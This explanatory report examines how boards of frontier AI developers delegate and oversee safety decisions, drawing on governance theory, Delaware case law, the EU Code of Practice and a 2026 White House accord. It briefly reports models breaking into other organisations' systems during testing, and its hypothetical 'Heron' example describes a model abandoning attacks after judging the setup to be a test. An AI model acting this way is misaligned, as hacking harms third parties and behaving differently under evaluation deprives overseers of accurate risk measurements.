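# How boards of frontier AI developers oversee their chief executives' safety decisions

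## What does a board decide, and what does it leave to the chief executive?

A board of directors is a small group that holds final authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives below them, runs the company day to day. The chief executive usually sits on the board too, but outsiders with other jobs often hold most of the seats.

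Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies must regularly make safety decisions, which are choices that change the risk their systems pose, such as whether a new model is safe enough to train, use in-house or sell. A board could in principle make any of these decisions, but boards leave most of them to the chief executive, largely for reasons that apply to boards everywhere.

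### What directors do, and how little time they have

Directors don't agree on what their job is. In one survey covered by *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a review of research on boards, 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45% said they oversee top managers, and 26% mentioned hiring and firing them. Few of the directors surveyed were American.

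OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began as start-ups, where investors usually take board seats to protect their money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) says a start-up's board usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and the budget, and advises on long-term questions such as a sale of the company. Fan and Nguyen don't list product safety among these duties, but they want lawmakers to add it by requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board.

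Time is the tighter limit on what a board can decide. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) finds that a typical board of a large American company has about ten members and meets about eight times a year. Neither number has changed much in decades, although regulators and investors keep adding subjects for boards to oversee, from money laundering to cybersecurity. Committees haven't made up for this by meeting more often. At 24 of the largest companies, board and committee meetings together fell from about 38 a year in 2015 to about 35 in 2023.

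Individual directors work longer than they used to. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) puts an independent director's year at more than 300 hours, up from under 250 a decade earlier. A 2024 survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart gave lower figures of 242 hours for directors of public companies and 148 for directors of private ones. Even 300 hours is only seven and a half working weeks to cover everything the company does.

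Directors spend much of that time reading the "board pack" that management sends out before a meeting. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by a firm that sells services to boards. According to the study, the typical pack at a large company is about 600 pages long, and directors spend three to four hours on it, or roughly twenty seconds a page. Directors can't approve every choice a company makes, so they have to delegate. The law lets them do this, but they keep a duty to oversee.

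### Who proposes and who approves

The standard account of how boards delegate comes from two economists, Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They split any decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which somebody draws up a proposal;
- ratification, in which somebody chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which somebody carries out the chosen proposal;
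- monitoring, in which somebody measures how the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that no manager should have sole charge of both for the same decision, because the managers of a large company bear only a small share of the gains and losses from what they decide, and shareholders bear most of the rest.

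The board is the highest level of decision control, but on Fama and Jensen's account it delegates most decision management and much decision control to people inside the company. A vice-president, for example, might approve an engineer's plan. The board keeps the right to ratify and monitor major policy initiatives, and to hire, fire and pay the top managers.

Organizations delegate decisions to people lower down because those people hold what "Separation of Ownership and Control" calls "specific information", detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. When many people each hold a piece of it, letting them decide often takes less effort than teaching someone else what they know. This applies to frontier developers, where the people who spent a month testing a model know things about it that they can't fully convey in a memo.

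The theory fits safety less well in another respect. Fama and Jensen are concerned with shareholders' money, and they count the share price among the outside checks on managers. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, add that boards rely heavily on share prices to judge management because nearly everything else they know about the company comes from management. But a share price is a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster, and the victims may own no shares. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and then settled around $1.3 trillion. Neither figure would help a director decide whether the company's next model is safe to train.

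Some developers have changed their legal form to address part of this. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This widens what directors have to weigh but doesn't give them more time or better information.

### The main safety decisions

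Developers also bind themselves, to a degree, through safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, to the safeguards the developer must have in place, and sets out who decides. It leaves plenty to judgement. The main safety decisions, with cases from 2026, are these:

- Starting a large training run. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards first, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported.
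- Using a model internally. Staff can put a model to work, even on building its successor, before any customer sees it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, Scripps News reported.
- Releasing a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
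- Setting the level of safeguards. OpenAI's policy is now to train its frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- Pausing work already under way. OpenAI has also paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
- Changing the safety framework or the standards under it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had raised the bar a model must clear before training starts, Mathur reported.
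- Disclosing an incident. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. It did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU.

A reserved decision is one that the chief executive may not take without the board's approval. Each company chooses which decisions to reserve, but the general pattern suggests which ones those would be. A new safety framework and the release of a flagship model look most like Fama and Jensen's "major policy initiatives", so directors are likeliest to see those. They may see a training run as a question about money, because it is a very large item in the budget. Internal use and the exact level of safeguards look like implementation, so a board would rarely see either. Pauses and disclosures often can't wait for the next meeting, so directors may well hear of them afterwards.

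OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This description doesn't specify how often or how closely the committee looks at a particular determination.

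The year's incidents suggest that some of the decisions boards rarely see are important. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into other organisations during testing, when no release decision was pending. Mathur reported that Amodei has since called for a law requiring developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.

### How a release decision reaches the board

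Even when a decision reaches the board, other people have chosen the form in which it is presented. Suppose a company has a model called Heron. The company's safety framework requires it to build stronger safeguards before release if Heron can take over a well-defended simulated network in more than 10% of attempts.

The testers set up 20 networks and let Heron attack each one ten times. It succeeds in 14 of the 200 runs (7%), all on three of the networks, where it gets in nearly half the time. In nine other runs it gets most of the way, writes that the setup looks like a test, and stops. The testers have two weeks, so they drop a planned round in which Heron would have had better tools. The testers choose which tests to run and which transcripts to describe, and their 60-page report leaves out most of what the 200 transcripts contain, as well as any results from the dropped round.

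The head of the safety team cuts the 60 pages to four. She reports the 7% rate, that it is under the threshold, that the team's confidence is moderate, and that two of her staff want two more weeks of testing. She leaves out the clustering on three networks and the margin of error, although 14 successes in 200 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to about 11%. She also counts the nine abandoned runs as failures and does not mention them. That is defensible, but counting them as successes would have made the rate 23 in 200, or 11.5%, and put Heron over the threshold.

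The chief executive turns the four pages into a one-page recommendation to release on the planned date with extra monitoring. He leaves out the phrase "moderate confidence" and changes the request for another fortnight to "the team considered further testing". He also doesn't mention that a rival plans to launch the same month, though this influenced him.

The directors get one slide. The chief executive and the company secretary have given Heron ten minutes on an agenda that also includes the budget and an acquisition. According to the slide, all test results were below the thresholds and release is on the 14th. The 7% figure has been left out, and so has the option of waiting two weeks, which was the only real choice the board had. The directors ask about press coverage and approve the release.

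Nobody told the board anything false, and in Fama and Jensen's terms the directors ratified the decision. But whether Heron needed stronger safeguards depended on how to count nine runs, and the head of the safety team had settled that two steps earlier, probably without thinking of it as a decision about release.

### The two parts of the information gap

A board may lack information its chief executive has, and it may lack the expertise to judge that information. Heron's directors had both problems. Nobody told them about the nine runs or the staff who wanted more time. If somebody had, they would have had to judge whether a model that stops because it suspects a test should count as able to finish the attack. Most directors couldn't assess that, and specialists might well disagree about it.

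In the vendor's study that Shapira and colleagues cite, 42% of directors said that managers were not upfront enough about bad news in their briefings. The vendor has an interest in the answer, and these are directors' impressions, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often directors lack information. Adams and colleagues describe a theoretical model of the same problem, in which the chief executive knows what a project is worth and the board doesn't. If the board dismisses only those who fail to go ahead with a project, some chief executives will go ahead with bad ones to keep their jobs. Adams and colleagues also doubt that a board can detect managers' wrongdoing directly, and think that at best it depends on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Google's disclosure in September, which followed a newspaper's inquiry, shows how the press can force information out, though the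 public record doesn't settle what Google's directors already knew.

Fama and Jensen expected boards to get round this problem by drawing information from managers below the chief executive. They also expected several senior managers to sit on the board, where the chief executive could not easily punish them for speaking. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, tested a version of this idea, describing the chief executive as an "information gatekeeper" to outside directors. They found that chief executives tended to have lower pay and less influence when insiders made up a larger share of the board, though the association weakened as the number of insiders grew. This is a correlation, and Adams and colleagues warn against reading such results as cause and effect, because companies choose their boards to suit the problems they already have.

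Candour alone would not help directors who can't assess what they hear. In the same vendor's study, 57% of directors had trouble picking out the key messages in their board papers. Boards are gaining expertise slowly. Sikora finds that the share of directors who list technology skills in their biographies has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years. Boards can hire outside experts, and directors do get better at reading familiar kinds of report, but frontier models change so quickly that this experience helps them less. Even at ordinary public companies, Gilson and Gordon call the usual outside director "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

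Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that the information gap makes outside directors effective. They are probably partly right. A person who doesn't know the business may ask a naive question that insiders have stopped asking. One of Heron's directors, for example, might have asked what the model did in the runs it failed. But the question only helps if the answer is honest and the director can judge it.

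Sending directors more material to keep them informed can make it harder for them to assess what they get. Shapira and colleagues point out that a manager can more easily hide a damaging fact from an overloaded board by burying it in the papers it receives. If Heron's directors had received all 60 pages of the testers' report, they would have spent about twenty minutes on it at their usual pace.

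## What does the law ask of directors who delegate safety decisions?

Heron's directors approved a release after ten minutes and one slide. If Heron later caused serious harm, a court would probably not hold them liable, because American company law protects directors who trust their managers in good faith. The directors' main legal duty is to try to make sure news of serious problems can reach them, and to respond when it does.

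Delaware law matters most here. A company's directors must follow the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which is Delaware for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. xAI is an exception because its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas company. Delaware's rules come from a statute and from the decisions of the Court of Chancery, where judges hear company disputes without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court, which hears appeals.

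### Why directors may rely on the chief executive

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow a board to let others run the company. Under section 142, the bylaws or a board resolution set the duties of officers, including the chief executive. A board can therefore give its chief executive as much or as little say over safety as it likes, and it can reserve any safety decision for itself.

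Section 141(c) lets a board delegate its powers to a committee of one or more directors. At companies incorporated since July 1996, such a committee can do almost anything the full board can, except change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires shareholders to vote on. Releasing a model isn't one of those matters, so a board could give a safety committee the final decision on releases.

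Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and committees. They may also rely on outside experts if the expert was chosen with reasonable care and they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Directors need experts to value a company, for example, because valuation is subjective and uncertain (Uebler, 2020). Estimating the danger of a new model is at least as uncertain. According to *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, in the online casebook H2O, directors can't be expected to verify every detail, but their reliance has to be reasonable. A director who knew that Heron's testers had asked for two more weeks could not safely rely on a slide that left out the request.

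The last protection is the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted with due care and in good faith, courts presume that they decided properly and won't second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. The duty of care is easy to meet, because a plaintiff has to show gross negligence to prove a breach.

Directors have occasionally failed to meet this standard. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had seen no documents about the price and had relied mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. Heron's directors spent less time than that. But in 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to put a clause in their charters freeing directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one, though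 it can't excuse bad faith or disloyalty.

A board that picks a chief executive it trusts, listens to his reports and approves what he recommends is legally safe if it has no reason to doubt him, and this remains largely true even if the reports are wrong.

### The duty of oversight

These protections mostly cover decisions directors make. Delaware's courts also developed, case by case, a duty of oversight that covers problems directors never looked at.

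Directors' duty to oversee their company began with *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it. Prosecutors treated some of the payments as illegal kickbacks, and the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its board had compliance policies and had taken legal advice, but didn't know that employees were breaking the law. Shareholders sued the directors, and Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure an adequate system exists for keeping them informed. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so, and Allen thought such a claim might be the hardest in company law to win.

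*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) made that test settled law. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file the reports of suspicious transactions that the law required. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank already had policies for this, and an employee had not followed them. The board lacked knowledge of the failure, but it did have a reporting system. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, upheld the dismissal of the suit against fifteen present and former directors. Under the court's test, directors breach the duty in either of two ways:

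- they completely fail to set up a reporting system or controls;
- they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of risks that need their attention.

In both cases the directors must have known that they were failing to do their job. The court classed this as disloyalty, so the charter clause on carelessness doesn't protect them.

For over a decade plaintiffs nearly always lost. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how they could get further. Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak,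 which allegedly never reached the board. The board's minutes for that year didn't mention them.

Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report contamination. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court held that compliance and inspections didn't show any effort by the board itself. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it, and the court let the suit go ahead. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty also applies to developers that haven't listed their shares.

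The 2021 Boeing ruling is the closest of these cases to a frontier developer's situation, because it involved a complicated product whose safety most directors couldn't judge. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. They also alleged that managers sent the board safety information when they chose to, and that after the first crash the directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

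The Court of Chancery held that Boeing's shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure in the *Stone* test. The company's managers had safety processes, but the court examined what the board had done. JD Supra reports that the court found a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and that the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the settlement. Both this ruling and *Marchand* came before trial, at a stage when judges assume the alleged facts are true, so neither establishes that the directors acted in bad faith.

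*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must also set up ways to gather information and must pass serious warnings upward, though usually only within their own area of work. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

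A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so this duty covers whatever he learns about safety. Heron's chief executive described a request for two more weeks of testing as something the team had "considered". That is closer to a breach than anything his directors did, but a plaintiff bringing an oversight claim would still have to show bad faith. The head of the safety team might also owe the duty if she counts as an officer.

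### Good faith and correct judgement

None of these rulings requires a board to be right about a risk. Gibson Dunn (2006) quotes *Stone* on this point: where there were no warning signs, a court looks at what directors did to secure a reasonable reporting system and doesn't second-guess them after a bad outcome. Judges see a decision only after the harm, when the warning signs look clearer, and they know less than the company about its products. Allen added that a test that is hard for plaintiffs to meet makes it easier to find good people to serve on boards.

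This gives directors a reason to set up a committee, a schedule and a reporting line, and to keep minutes, but much less reason to learn enough to question what they hear. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing ruling that boards should document their safety oversight so that they can show it to shareholders who ask for records. Good records may come from careful work, but a board could also keep them for meetings like the one on Heron.

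### Would AI safety count as "mission critical"?

A court would probably consider model safety essential to OpenAI and Anthropic. Frontier models are their main product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's, and their own safety frameworks describe how those models could cause mass harm. The argument is harder to make for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. But Boeing also sold several kinds of product, and the court readily called the safety of its airliners essential.

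Whether unsafe AI breaks any law is harder to settle. Successful oversight claims have usually involved rules that a company had to follow, such as those on food or aviation, and courts have been reluctant to extend such claims to other dangers. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because judging business risk is the board's job. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for the company, and the responsible committees had not reported on it to the full board for more than two years. But the court found poor oversight rather than bad faith, and noted that the plaintiffs hadn't identified a law the company had broken.

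A suit over AI safety would be somewhat stronger now than a few years ago, when it would have looked a lot like the SolarWinds case. California, for example, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer whose models break into other organisations' systems during tests may also face claims under computer-crime laws, though those laws usually depend on a person's intent. A board that knew its company was breaking its published framework would be in a much worse position than one whose company had only misjudged a new danger.

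Jessica Lewis, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, said on the firm's podcast that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI. She added that two recent oversight claims on other subjects had survived an early attempt to dismiss them, which is unusual. No suit accusing a frontier developer's directors of failing to oversee AI safety appears to have become public since. In the nearest case, which concerned privacy, shareholders accused Meta's directors of letting the company break an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission over users' data. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial, so the court never ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty.

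### What a shareholder would have to prove

Suppose Heron is released, criminals use it to shut down a hospital network, and the company pays $500 million in fines and settlements. The hospitals could sue the company for their own losses, but only a shareholder could enforce the directors' duty of oversight, through a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf. Any money recovered would go to the company.

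The shareholder would first ask for records under section 220 of the same Delaware statute. In 2025 Delaware limited these requests mostly to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers a board received. For Heron, those would be the minutes and one slide. The shareholder probably wouldn't get the testers' 60 pages, because they never went to the board.

Next, the shareholder would have to explain why the board shouldn't decide whether to sue, usually by showing with specific facts that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or depend on someone who does. The shareholder would also need facts suggesting bad faith, and a link between the oversight failure and the $500 million.

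Heron's directors would very likely win. The company had a safety framework and a testing team, and the release was on the board's agenda, so the directors hadn't completely failed to set up a system. They hadn't ignored a warning either, because the disagreement over the nine runs never reached them. The result might change if a tester had written to a director about those runs and the director had done nothing. It might also change if the company had no rule about which safety findings managers must send to the board, since the case would then look more like Blue Bell.

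### What public benefit status adds

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives a board a legal basis for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. Directors of ordinary companies can usually justify a delay too, by arguing that it protects the business in the long run, but they have to tie it to the shareholders' interests.

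The same section makes the balance hard to challenge. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it. Directors owe no separate duty to the public or to people a model might hurt. Under section 366, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. For a private company worth $1 trillion, that would mean $20 billion of shares. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Now that Anthropic is listed, an investor with $2 million of its shares can bring a claim. These limits don't apply to an ordinary oversight suit, which a shareholder can bring with a single share if they owned it at the time of the failure.

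OpenAI has an additional constraint, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to its restructuring in 2025.

### The EU Code and the White House Accord

Delaware law lets a board design its own oversight. Two voluntary documents are more specific. The first is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

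That chapter deals with "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and divides responsibility for them into four parts:

- oversight, which should go to a committee of the board in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body;
- ownership of the risks, which should go to executives in charge of the work that creates them;
- support and monitoring, which should go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run that work;
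- assurance, in which internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, tell the supervisory body whether the arrangements are adequate.

The split between the second and third parts matters most for a board that relies on its chief executive, because it separates the executive who checks the risks from the one trying to finish the model. Signatories also agree to give each of these people enough money, staff and information to do the job. This part of the Code doesn't require the board to approve training runs or releases. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying Act.

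The second document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has four layers. Each company is to have internal controls on its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. An "independent committee of the board" oversees the teams and auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

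This is close to the safety committee that Fan and Nguyen wanted lawmakers to require, but no law requires it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can largely choose how its auditor examines it. The committee's listed tasks don't include approving or blocking a release. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

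The Accord could still affect directors' liability, even though nobody can enforce it directly. If an auditor tells a board committee that the company's controls don't work, the directors can no longer claim they didn't know. If they then did nothing, a shareholder would have much of the evidence needed to prove the second kind of failure in *Stone*.

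## Should a board trust its chief executive or check the details?

Delaware law largely leaves this choice to the board. The better approach for a given safety decision depends mostly on whether the company could undo a mistake and whether the directors could use the evidence if they had it.

### The two models

Under high-trust delegation, the board chooses a chief executive it trusts, sets broad limits and rarely steps in. Under detailed oversight, the board or one of its committees reviews the evidence behind individual safety decisions, some of which need its approval. The table shows what directors do at each stage of a decision such as a release.

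| Stage | High-trust delegation | Detailed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose the chief executive, approve the safety framework and set a few limits | Do the same, then list the reserved decisions and the evidence they want for each |
| During | Stay out, unless the chief executive asks for advice or wants to cross a limit | Read the test results, question the testers, then approve, delay or refuse |
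| After | Judge the chief executive on results over a year or more, and replace him if they lose confidence in him | Check that managers met any conditions, review incidents and revise the list |

Heron's board kept the right to approve the release but looked at almost no evidence, so it neither left the decision to the chief executive nor checked the details. The directors would have done no worse by openly leaving the release to the chief executive, and everybody would have known whose decision it was.

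### Limits without approvals

Many boards work somewhere between trusting the chief executive and checking the details. John Carver, an American writer on boards, developed one way to do this, Policy Governance, which is best known among charities and public bodies. According to the International Policy Governance Association's *The Ten Principles of Policy Governance*, which Carver approved, a board writes two kinds of instruction for its chief executive. "Ends" describe the results the organisation should achieve, for whom and at what cost. "Executive limitations" rule out methods the board would not accept even if they worked.

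The chief executive may do anything the board's rules don't forbid, and may act on any reasonable interpretation of those rules. If directors think a rule leaves too much room, they add detail until they would accept any reasonable interpretation of it. Later, they check whether the chief executive's interpretation was reasonable and whether the data show that the chief executive followed it.

Carver disliked routine approvals because he thought they made boards follow their staff's agenda and lose sight of larger questions. Under his principles, a board also may not give a committee any job that duplicates or interferes with the chief executive's. A safety committee that could hold back a release would probably break that rule, although his method lets a board approve things when an outside authority requires it.

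Heron's board could have used this method to write a limit such as "Do not release a model that can take over a well-defended network in more than 10% of attempts, unless stronger safeguards are in place." The chief executive would then have had to explain how he interpreted it. Oakland Community College in Michigan has policies of this type, which require its chief executive to give the board an interpretation of each policy, the reasons that interpretation is reasonable and evidence of compliance, and to tell the board about any actual or expected breach.

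Under a rule like Oakland's, Heron's chief executive would have had to defend in writing the decision to count abandoned runs as failures. But the head of the safety team had never told him about those runs, so the board's limit would have worked only if he had imposed a similar one on her. The directors would also have had to decide whether his interpretation was reasonable, which takes some of the expertise they lacked.

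### Open information at Netflix

Netflix kept decisions with its chief executive but gave directors far more information than most boards get. Larcker and Tayan (2018), in *Netflix Approach to Governance*, describe two practices. The first is that directors sit in on management meetings:

- one director attends the monthly meeting of the top seven executives;
- one or two attend the quarterly meeting of the top 90;
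- two to four attend a two-day quarterly gathering of the top 500 employees.

They watch without taking part, and can question executives afterwards.

The second practice is a memo of 20 to 40 pages, in continuous prose, which directors receive a few days before each board meeting. Specialists write the sections on their own areas, and all the top 90 executives can read it. The memo links to the analysis behind each section. Directors can open any document on the company's internal systems and ask the writers questions in the memo itself. Directors spend four to six hours preparing, which isn't much more than directors elsewhere reportedly spend on a board pack, and the meetings are mostly discussion.

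At Netflix, 90 people who know the business see what the directors see, which makes it harder for a chief executive to mislead the board. Reed Hastings started this practice as chief executive for a different reason. He wanted directors to understand the company well enough not to sell it too cheaply if somebody made a high offer. Anthropic has since announced his appointment to its board.

The evidence that Netflix's system works comes from interviews with Hastings, some of his executives and seven outside directors, all of whom had reason to speak well of it. The directors said it had given them the confidence to approve heavy spending on programmes. The system didn't prevent Qwikster, a plan to move DVD rental into a separate company. Netflix's shares fell 19% on the announcement and by as much as 70% over the following year. The company recovered, but a frontier developer might not be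 able to reverse a mistake about safety.

Directors disagreed about whether other companies could copy Netflix's approach, and one doubted that an older, established company could. Copying it would be especially hard for a frontier developer. Heron's directors could have opened all 200 transcripts, but someone who had never seen a model abandon an attack might not have recognized the nine that mattered. Wide access also creates legal risk. Netflix's general counsel accepted that the memos might come out in a lawsuit, but a developer's lawyers might be less willing to accept this, because directors can breach their duty of oversight by ignoring warnings.

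### The case for trust

Supporters of high-trust delegation can cite speed, expertise, accountability and candour. The argument from speed holds for emergencies. A board that meets eight times a year can't deal with a model that is breaking into another company's network tonight, so somebody inside the company has to be able to stop it. But a large training run takes months to plan, and a company usually sets its own release dates, so decisions about training and release can wait for a board meeting.

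Expertise is a better reason to trust a chief executive. One Netflix director told Larcker and Tayan that Hastings thought a competent, honest executive team knew far more about the company than its board could, so the board should keep to strategy. Executives at a frontier developer surely know far more than their board too. Their expertise is a reason to trust the chief executive's estimate of how likely a model is to help criminals. But that estimate doesn't determine how much of the risk the company should impose on other people, so expertise is a much weaker reason to let him decide that alone.

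The third argument is that a chief executive who decides alone can't share the blame. If the board approved Heron's release and the release went wrong, directors would find it awkward to dismiss the chief executive for it. The International Policy Governance Association similarly argues that a board which prescribes methods lets its chief executive escape responsibility for results.

Judging a chief executive by their record works well for sales, where results arrive every quarter, but badly for rare disasters. If a chief executive takes a 1% chance of a disaster with each release, there is still about an 82% chance that nothing will have gone wrong after 20 releases. Their record would then look the same as that of someone who took no such risks.

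One argument for trust is that checking can make a chief executive less candid, which leaves the board knowing less. A version of this argument comes from stewardship theory, which Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson developed in 1997 as an alternative to the view that managers mostly serve themselves. They argue that some managers, whom they call "stewards", identify with their organisation and want it to succeed, and that tight control frustrates them and makes them less useful. Whether a manager acts as a steward depends, in their view, on the manager's psychology and work situation.

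"Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management" treats the relationship between a board and its chief executive as a choice by both sides. The organisation does best if the board trusts the chief executive and he acts as a steward, putting the organisation's interests ahead of his own. If the board controls a steward, he feels betrayed and may start to act selfishly. If it trusts a selfish chief executive, he takes advantage of it. If both sides expect selfishness, the board's controls at least limit the damage.

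A board that trusts its chief executive without checking the details relies on that person's character, and at a frontier developer the possible loss is much larger than the gain from better morale. Sincerity isn't enough to justify that trust, because a chief executive who believes the world is safer if the company stays ahead may take bigger risks for that reason than one who only wants money.

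### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, give a version of the candour argument that doesn't depend on the chief executive's feelings. Their starting point is that a board both advises its chief executive and monitors him. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The chief executive knows something that the board doesn't, and decides whether to share it.
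2. If he shares it, the directors can give better advice, which he values.
3. The same information also makes them more effective monitors, so they are more likely to interfere, which he dislikes.
4. Independent directors monitor harder than friendly ones, so telling them costs him more.
5. If the board is strict enough, the cost exceeds the value of the advice, and he says nothing.

Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendly board that learns more and interferes less.

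This example uses invented numbers to show how this could work for Heron. Suppose the chief executive does know about the nine runs. He would gain 10 points from the board's advice on them and lose 40 if the board reversed his decision. A friendly board that knew about the runs would block the release 10% of the time. Telling it would lose him 4 points on average and gain him 10, so he tells it. A strict board would block the release half the time. Telling it would lose him 20 points on average for the same gain, so he keeps quiet. Because the strict board never hears of the problem, it approves the release every time and so blocks it less often than the friendly board does.

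The argument is weaker for safety than for strategy because it depends on the board giving useful advice. Directors who know little about hacking might offer advice worth only 2 points. Heron's chief executive would then keep quiet even with the friendly board, since he would lose 4 points by telling it. Friendly directors without expertise would hear no more than strict ones, and would do less with anything they did hear.

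The model also assumes that the information comes only from the chief executive. At a real developer, the testers and the head of the safety team have it too, and the chief executive gains less by withholding it if one of them might tell the board. Under the *McDonald's* ruling, the chief executive may also have a legal duty to pass on a serious warning.

Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have a single board with those that have two, one of which can advise while the other monitors. A board with a separate safety committee partly divides the roles this way. But the chief executive could speak freely to the advisers only if he thought the committee wouldn't hear about it, and the committee needs to hear about serious safety findings.

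### The case for checking

The case for detailed oversight begins with agency theory, whose classic statement is a 1976 paper by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. In this theory, a principal hires an agent to act for them. The agent has his own interests, and the principal can't see everything he does or write a contract covering every situation. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* lists shirking and misdirected effort among the results. The principal can respond by monitoring the agent, paying him according to results, or both. Both have costs, and Jensen and Meckling count the cost of monitoring and any remaining losses as part of the cost of using an agent.

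Pay is a poor way to get a chief executive to prioritize safety. A board can measure revenue every quarter, but it can't easily measure a disaster that didn't happen. Rewarding revenue gives the chief executive a reason to focus on it, even if nobody wants safety neglected. Paying for a lack of incidents could be worse, because the chief executive could earn the money by not reporting them.

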